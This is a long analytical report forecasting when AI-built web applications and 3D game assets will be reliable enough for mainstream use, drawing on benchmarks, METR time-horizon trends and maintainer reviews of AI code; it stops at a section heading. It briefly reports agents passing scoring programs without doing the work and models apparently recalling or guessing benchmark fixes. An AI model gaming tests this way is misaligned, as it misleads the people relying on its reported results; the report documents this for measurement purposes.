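# Forecasting when AI-generated software and 3D content will be reliable enough for mainstream use

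## What is being forecast, and how reliable is reliable enough

AI systems can now turn a plain-language description into a working computer program or a 3D object. The results range from excellent to wrong, and most people will not rely on them until they are right often enough for what they want to do. A forecast of when that will happen must first define "right" and "often enough", because the answer depends heavily on how serious a mistake is and whether anyone notices it.

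On the software side, the product is a code agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A code agent is a language model connected to tools such as a terminal. It plans a program, writes the files, installs the outside packages it needs, runs the result and corrects it until it works. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested both agents on 100 written specifications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Each agent built every specification twice. The median application took about three minutes, and 386 of the 400 ran without repair. Ordering software this way without reading the code is called vibe coding.

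A 3D generator takes a sentence or a picture and returns a textured mesh, which is a surface of connected flat polygons wrapped in images that give it colour and material. *Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025) describes one such system, from Tencent. One module produces a detailed shape from one or more images, and another splits the shape into parts, such as the barrel and magazine of a rifle. A third rebuilds the surface with fewer, better arranged polygons. The last adds joints and bones for animation, and the system exports the object to Unity or Unreal Engine, which studios use to build games.

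Forecasts about AI-generated software and 3D content often treat capability, reliability and adoption as one thing, though they arrive at different times. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. In early 2026, the best models could build a working web application from a plain-language specification, but not reliably. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) found that the top five models delivered an application that passed every test in 8.8% of cases.

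Reliability is how often the output is right, over repeated attempts and varied requests of the same kind. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on research-assistant and customer-service tasks, running each model five times on each task. Agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts, and 24 months of model releases brought only small gains in overall reliability. The tasks didn't include application building or 3D work, and the newest models tested date from mid-2026, so the finding is more a reason to measure capability and reliability separately than an estimate of reliability for either product.

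Adoption is how many people use the output. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from a computing-research workshop, cites 2025 surveys in which 83.5% to 90% of developers used AI, mostly to write limited pieces of code under human supervision. Developers adopted AI for this supervised work before it was reliable. Mainstream use here means routine use by ordinary customers or firms without a specialist repairing each output, which is more demanding than supervised use.

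### The break-even success rate

Suppose a correct output is worth V to the person who ordered it, and an error that nobody notices costs L. If the output is right with probability p, someone who uses every output unchecked gains, on average,

pV − (1 − p)L

per order. That is better than not using the output at all when

p > L / (V + L).

With V = $100, the threshold is 50% if L = $100 and 99% if L = $9,900. A decent alternative raises the threshold. If hiring a programmer would have left the buyer $40 better off, p has to exceed (L + $40) / (V + L), which is 70% with the $100 loss and 99.4% with the $9,900 loss.

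If the buyer pays c for a check that catches every error, and throws faulty output away, the average gain becomes pV − c. Checking beats unchecked use when c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss it prevents. At p = 0.9, that limit is $10 when an error costs $100 and $990 when an error costs $9,900. But c must also be less than pV, or the buyer does better without the product.

Three invented cases, each with V = $100, show how far apart the thresholds can lie.

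| Product | Cost of an unnoticed error | Unchecked use breaks even at | Cost of a check | Checked use breaks even at | Skipping the check pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background prop in a game | $10 | 9% | $4 | 4% | 60% |
| Personal script | $100 | 50% | $30 | 30% | 70% |
| Payment system | $9,900 | 99% | $60 | 60% | 99.4% |

If one success rate rose steadily for all three, the prop would become usable first and the payment system last. The payment system would also spend a long time between 60% and 99.4%, where people would use it only if someone checked it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that people could work well alongside an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures, but should not let it run unattended.

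Models also seem to fail more often on products where errors do more harm. The best model that Tran and colleagues tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 71% of tests on applications that needed no outside services and 30% on those that needed both email and payments. Only seven applications needed both, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Real checks also miss some errors. A check that catches a share q of the errors is better than unchecked use only when c < q(1 − p)L, and q depends on whether the error can be seen. If a generated chair has five legs, anyone can see the mistake, so q is close to one, c is close to zero, and the buyer asks for another chair. But a web shop can take orders correctly while a stranger reads its customer list. A buyer who clicks through every page won't find that flaw, and Burns and colleagues note that people without a programming background lack the adversarial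 habits needed to look for it.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often AI-generated code works but is insecure. They took 150 known vulnerabilities, removed the code around each at three scales, and had six models rewrite it from descriptions that covered only what the code should do. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, but at most 25.1% both worked and passed a security test that replayed an attack. In one case, Kimi K3 rebuilt a file-import service, expanded its own test to 33 checks, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because an uploaded file could make the program create any kind of internal object the file named.

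GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on about 89% of the tasks and was also secure on about 25%, which leaves 64% with a flaw that ordinary use would not reveal. If V and L in the break-even sum are both $100 and visibly broken output is discarded at no cost, a buyer who trusts code that seems to work expects to gain $89 per order, but would lose about $40 if every hidden flaw did its full damage. Many flaws never would, and ordinary orders should fare better than these tasks, which favor hard cases and come from places where programmers had already made a dangerous mistake. Still, the error rates users report mostly count visible errors, so they are the wrong measure for software that handles money.

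*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) extends the calculation to a worker who also chooses how hard to check and redoes the task by hand after finding an error. For any given amount of checking, the worker's average gain changes linearly with the share of work handed to the AI, so the best share is nearly always everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to spot errors, can therefore move someone from manual work to full delegation. Use would rise more smoothly across many people with different skills and stakes, though it could rise abruptly for any one kind of job.

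Their model also separates the worker's loss from the employer's. Suppose an error costs $9,900, but only $100 of that falls on the worker who decides whether to check. That worker will start using unchecked output once p passes 50%, even though the firm as a whole should wait for 99%. Widespread use is therefore weak evidence that a product has become reliable enough.

### Once in five tries, or five times in five

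How useful a 90% success rate is depends on whether the user needs one attempt to succeed or all of them. If each attempt succeeds independently with p = 0.9, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, respectively, where k is the number of attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which every customer has to get the right result.

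Testers estimate pass@k and pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes. The estimate of pass^k is the fraction of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeded in nine of ten runs, half of the possible sets of five runs avoid the failure, so pass^5 is 50%. Every set of five contains at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds on performance, and a wide gap between them as a sign that a system can do a task but not dependably. The average doesn't show this gap. A system that always succeeds on nine kinds of request and always fails on a tenth also averages 90%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90%, and its users can learn which kind of request to avoid.

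Which figure a buyer should use depends on how visible the errors are. An artist who asks for five chairs and keeps the best one should look at pass@5. A firm that orders five payment pages and publishes them all without inspection should look at pass^5, and the many demonstrations that show one good result out of several attempts have little bearing on its decision.

### The reference questions

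Two questions, one for each product, pin the forecast down. Either can carry any date, and their resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true, have to be strict enough that the forecast can be scored afterwards. The software question is:

> By the stated date, will an AI product on general sale build small web applications with user accounts and payments for people who cannot program, with at least 90% of orders passing an independent acceptance and security test without human edits to the code?

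The buyer writes an order of up to one page in plain language and may report faults, also in plain language, for one working day. The version delivered at the end of that day is the one judged. Testers with no tie to the vendor write the acceptance test before delivery, and an order passes only if every required function works. A random sample of at least 400 orders keeps the standard error near 1.5 percentage points when the true pass rate is 90%; with 100 orders it would be 3 points.

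Tran and colleagues had AI models click through finished applications and compared their step-by-step verdicts with those of human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched the reviewers' 86% of the time, and GPT-5.2's only 36%. An automated tester is therefore acceptable here only if its verdicts have first matched human verdicts on a sample.

An order fails on security if the testers can take over an account, read or change another user's data, alter a payment or run their own code on the server. Requiring a clean report from scanning software would be a poor substitute, because nearly every application would fail, including harmless ones. Andročec ran a fixed set of scanners over his 400 applications and, after setting aside likely false alarms, had 6,721 findings, about 17 per application. He did not confirm that any were exploitable.

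The question also needs a rule about security instructions, because they change the result. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's results that both worked and were secure rose from about 25% to 46%. In Andročec's experiment, a paragraph of security requirements cut security findings by about a third but roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared. A buyer who cannot program would not know to write such a paragraph. Under the reference question, the vendor may build such requirements into the product's scaffold (the software around the model), but nobody may coach the buyer.

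The 3D question is:

> By the stated date, will a 3D generator on general sale turn at least 90% of requests for ordinary props into assets that technical artists accept into a game engine without repair?

An ordinary prop is an object, such as a crate, lamp or chair, that does not need to move like a living thing. The requester supplies a sentence or one picture and takes the first result. Three technical artists, who prepare art for game engines, import the file into Unity or Unreal, place it in a scene under changing light, and vote on it without knowing which generator made it. The object passes if a majority approves it and it matches the request.

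The standard used here comes from the survey *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which counts an asset as production-ready only when it works in an engine without manual repair. The survey lists six requirements. Four apply to any prop: a closed, well-structured mesh; a texture map whose pieces do not overlap; materials free of painted-in lighting; and parts that remain editable. An object that takes part in a game's physics also needs a collision shape, mass and friction, and anything animated needs a skeleton. Existing benchmarks leave out most of these properties, so they overstate how much generated work a studio could use.

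Each question has a version about usage. For software, it is whether at least a quarter of the small firms that acquired a new web application with accounts and payments in the preceding 12 months put into service one whose code no person had edited. For 3D, it is whether at least a quarter of the ordinary props that studios added to commercial games over the same period came from a generator and were used without manual repair. Representative surveys would settle both. The threshold of a quarter is a convention, chosen because it is well above the share expected from early enthusiasts alone and well below saturation.

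Small changes of wording can move these dates a long way. If the software question required only that a model pass 90% of acceptance tests on average, it would already have come true. On 11 November 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard for *Vibe Code Bench*, the test that Tran and colleagues described, showed seven models above 90%, led by Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.77%. The best score in the paper, from March, was 61.8%.

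If the question instead requires 90% of applications to pass every test, the answer is still no: Vals AI reports that no model consistently delivers such applications. The test set has about nine and a half tests per application. If failures were independent, Fable 5.2's pass rate of 93.77% per test would make only about 54% of applications perfect, and reaching 90% would take a pass rate near 98.9%. But failures cluster, so more applications are perfect than this calculation suggests. For the top five models in March, it would have given under 1% perfect applications, while the actual figure was 8.8%. The 54% estimate is therefore probably too low for Fable 5.2, though by how much is unclear.

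*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) scored older models by the stricter rule on a different set of applications. Claude Opus 4.6 produced fully correct work on the first try 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 42% of the time. The security test in the reference question is an additional requirement, since neither the leaderboard nor the paper behind it examines security.

Forecasts of usage depend just as much on wording. According to the survey figures that Burns and colleagues cite, a forecast that most developers would use AI in their work had come true by 2025. That forecast would have been almost no help in predicting when a shop owner can let a program whose code no one has read handle customers' payments.

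## The trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete

The best models already pass more than 90% of the tests in *Vibe Code Bench*, so it will soon have little room left to show progress. A forecast needs a scale that covers several years. The best-known one for software comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes to do the work.

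A model's two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, and not to how long the model works by itself. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task has complete written instructions and a program that scores the result, so someone who has never seen the project can attempt it.

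METR paid professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They had to stop after eight hours and, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, earned extra for speed or success. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data and found that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

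Next, METR connects each model to a scaffold and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and correct those scores. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The chance of success on a task that takes people time t is p. A more able model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task gets twice as long. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t₅₀ = 2^(α/β). For any other success rate q, the horizon is

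t_q = t₅₀ × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β).

The smaller β is, the more slowly success falls with length, and the further the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon.

### From two seconds to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-tested 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR, and the Mythos estimate comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

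| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
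| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. The doubling time is 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR gives no separate figure for the years before 2023, but the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which is about 6.7 doublings in 49 months, or one roughly every 220 days.

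Part of this acceleration depends on which tasks METR chose. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR researcher, reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

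By spring 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set, and Metavert counts only five tasks that long among the 228. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, very different curves fit its results about equally well, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated and said the method needed longer tasks.

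METR published an extension on 20 November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations of public models. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles about every 3.6 months.

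That fits the earlier trend. METR posted the Mythos result of 16 hours in early May, and doubling that every 131 days gives about 45 hours by 20 November. The match is only rough, because the 16 hours was a lower bound and the set of tasks has changed, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

### From 50% to 99%

A 50% horizon is good for comparing models, but a buyer who cannot check the result needs a much higher success rate. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A tester would have to see a model pass about 300 different tasks of one length without a failure to be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%.

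Any 99% horizon is therefore an extrapolation, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple shape in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon then works like a half-life:

p = 2^(−t / t₅₀), so t_q = t₅₀ × log₂(1/q)

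The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take people up to about 14 minutes. To do eight-hour tasks at 99%, it would need a 50% horizon of 552 hours, or about 14 working weeks. Growing from 16 to 552 hours takes 5.1 doublings, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling.

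METR's fitted curves imply shorter time horizons at high reliability than the half-life model does. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted the original GPT-5 horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, compared with 0.32 under the half-life model. For o3, with horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, the ratio is 0.22. Each ratio determines β, so the curves can be extended to 99%. The table applies each curve to a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50%.

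| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings until the 99% horizon is 8 hours | Time at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes | 5.1 | 22 months |
| Logistic, o3's slope | 3.5 hours | 1.4 hours | 6 minutes | 6.3 | 27 months |
| Logistic, GPT-5's slope | 2.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 3.4 minutes | 7.1 | 31 months |

The gap is likely due partly to differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. A model can fail a short task every time because the task contains something it cannot do, which lowers the success rate at short lengths. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its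 runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

This limits what a buyer can gain by running the agent again. Even with a perfect check after every attempt, retries would have raised the share of those tasks GPT-5 solved from about half to roughly two thirds, because it never solved the others. Opus 4.6, a newer model, shows a similar limit on long tasks. Cotra writes that of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

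A few failures on very easy tasks can also change the estimate a lot. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a commenter suggested that Opus 4.5 would have had a much longer 80% horizon if it had not failed some tasks that take people less than a minute. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which shortens the horizons at high reliability.

All three 99% horizons in the table also fall in a range where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could take a model's 99% horizon from under two minutes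 to half an hour, so the difference between 3.4 and 14 minutes is not a reliable measure of a difference in ability.

### What the 22 months depend on

The pace of doubling affects the forecast most. At 89 days per doubling, the half-life calculation gives 15 months, and at 196 days it gives 33. Using GPT-5's slope instead of the half-life adds nine months. The forecast also depends on the true horizon of Mythos Preview. If it was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the date is four months later, and if it was 55 hours, the date is nearly eight months earlier.

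The calculation also assumes that horizons at high reliability grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But between o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by 49% and the 80% horizon by 25%. The slow gains in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured also suggest that high-reliability horizons grow more slowly. Two models are too few to establish that the gap is widening, but the 99% date could easily be later than calculated even if the published trend holds.

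The software reference question is less demanding because its threshold is 90%. A professional might need 40 hours to build a small web application with accounts and payments, though that figure is a guess. A 90% horizon of 40 hours requires a 50% horizon of 263 hours under the half-life model, or about 590 hours under GPT-5's slope. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026 and doubling every 131 days, the 50% horizon would reach those lengths in October 2027 and March 2028. METR's scoring does not include the reference question's security test. This range of dates is best used as a cross-check on forecasts made from application benchmarks.

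### How far the trend carries over to real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, the goal is clear, and a program can check whether the agent reached it. A shop owner's order for a website is vaguer, and part of the job is finding out what she wants. METR acknowledges this limitation. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. Open-source maintainers would also reject much of the code that passes automatic tests.

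The human times come from people new to the project. METR says a two-hour task should be understood as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and that someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. The freelancer is the right comparison for a small firm ordering its first web application, but the published horizons are too long for a company with its own programmers.

METR's main reply is that other kinds of work show similar exponential growth, at different absolute levels. If so, messiness pushes the forecast date back by a fixed amount. A horizon ten times shorter on real orders is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. But this calculation works only where the time a task takes humans predicts AI success. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found a low correlation for tasks that involve understanding video, and the relation does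 not hold on mixed freelance projects.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the level and growth rate of METR's time horizons are both wrong for real work. He estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, the same size as the step from a 16-hour horizon at 50% success to an eight-hour horizon at 99% success.

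A factor of 33 is probably too large for ordinary applications. The internal figures describe research at AI companies, which is probably further from METR's tasks than a small web application is. Naam's conversion is also an extrapolation, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection he answers. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, which would weaken METR's reply more than the factor of 33 does. If that continued, the delay would get longer every year, though four months is a short period to judge from.

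METR's November results also point to a gap between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easier when a program can recognise success. A program can test whether a checkout page works, but it is much harder to score whether an application suits the business that ordered it.

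The shortage of long tasks is a separate problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. Doubling the number of long tasks lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's uncertainty interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The longer tasks added in November should help further, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising steadily with human time beyond the current range. The rise could steepen, or it could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If it flattened, the horizon would rise sharply without much improvement in the model.

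Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also distort the doubling time.

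The pace may also change. METR argues for an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also sees no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. But the comparison of curves predates most of the recent models, and the doubling time shortens from 196 days to 131 and then 89 as the starting date gets later. Either continuing acceleration or a single speed-up around 2024 would produce that pattern.

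According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

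If time horizons sped up in the same proportion, the doubling time would fall from 89 days to about 45, and the 5.1 doublings needed to reach eight-hour tasks with 99% reliability would take seven or eight months. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, more than twice as long. A forecast made now should put most of its weight on doubling times between three and five months, and some on a much faster pace.

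## From passing tests to software that can be shipped

Professional programmers who review AI-written code reject much of what passes its tests. A time horizon of a working week would nearly settle the software reference question if every program that passed were fit to use. Only some of the programmers' reasons for rejecting code would matter to a shop owner who has ordered a web application.

From 2024 to early 2026, AI companies usually reported coding ability as a score on SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems is a past bug report or feature request from an open-source project, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. The model receives the report or request, along with the project's files from before a programmer resolved it. After the model edits the files, testers run two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set failed on the old code and should now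 pass. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches edits that break something else. If any test fails, the whole attempt fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems. Software engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned. Another tested fixes for three bugs, although the description covered only one. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of problems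 or their original fixes, which means the models had seen them in training.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated only 5% to 10%. If no model could solve the flawed problems, scores would stop near 84%. But Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the published fixes. Neither would help much with a new order, which has no published fix.

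OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks that Scale AI had released in September 2025. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that fail correct work, while others test so little that an incomplete fix passes. In May 2026, Scale AI completed SWE Atlas, another set of tasks, to cover more of the engineering cycle.

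### What maintainers reject

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had each taken programmers on two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours. It passed the projects' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without further work.

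Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do the core job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers had averaged for a task. That would save a programmer time, but a shop owner would have to hire someone to finish the work.

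In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 problems and five models, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 to correct for their strictness. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

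Maintainers rejected some changes over style or a project's conventions, and others because they did not solve the problem or solved it but broke something else. The models had one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after comments, so the study probably understates what an agent could achieve with feedback. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in every passing submission in 2025. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

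The 68% figure also affects how a forecast should be worded. If reviewers reject about a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, even excellent work would be unlikely to reach 90% acceptance when one reviewer gives a general verdict. The software reference question avoids this problem because the testers write down the required functions before delivery.

METR found weak evidence that the gap is widening. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). A forecast should allow for a gap between test scores and usable work, but this is too little evidence to assume that the gap grows every year.

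### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has built a benchmark based on what maintainers would accept. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task, setting out what would make them accept or refuse a change. A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, such as behaving correctly or, in some tasks, leaving unrelated files alone. A change that meets all of them earns a weighted score that also counts qualities such as readability. A model's average score is therefore at most the share of its changes that meet every blocking criterion.

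Some blocking criteria would not matter to the buyer of a small web application. One task requires a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines separately. The user sees the same text either way, but a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere else without the rest, so the maintainer would reject the model's code.

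Other criteria cover faults that customers would eventually notice. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements implied by the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the program, a thorough change fixes both. Cognition finds that models follow long, careful specifications very well but still struggle to infer what a user intends.

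Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on this version in October 2026, at 45.5%. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum computation setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at a cheaper setting.

Weaker models' scores fell far more when Cognition raised the standard. Opus 5.5 fell by nine points between versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the benchmark, while Kimi K3 fell by 26.5 points, from 44.2% to 17.7%. A vendor that runs its product on a cheaper model could be much further from the reference question's threshold than the leading models are.

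Scores also depend on how familiar the model is with the software it works in. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a public framework for building web applications. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, the model solved 18 or 19 of the tasks (86% or 90%) in all three. This consistency is encouraging for the kind of framework a small shop might use.

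In the same month, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reported a much lower score for the same model. Its ten tasks come from private company codebases and involve work such as billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. With only ten tasks, the true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower, but even the top of that range is well below the Rails result. Each company has its own rules and ways of writing code, and the agent has to work them out from the files.

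This also happens outside software. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Hidden tests | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Hidden tests on longer tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% |
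| FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | Maintainers' criteria | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| Rails tasks | Solving tasks in a public web framework | Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% |
| Real-SWE | Resolving tasks in private company code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Stricter maintainers' criteria on larger tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

### Why rewrites came first

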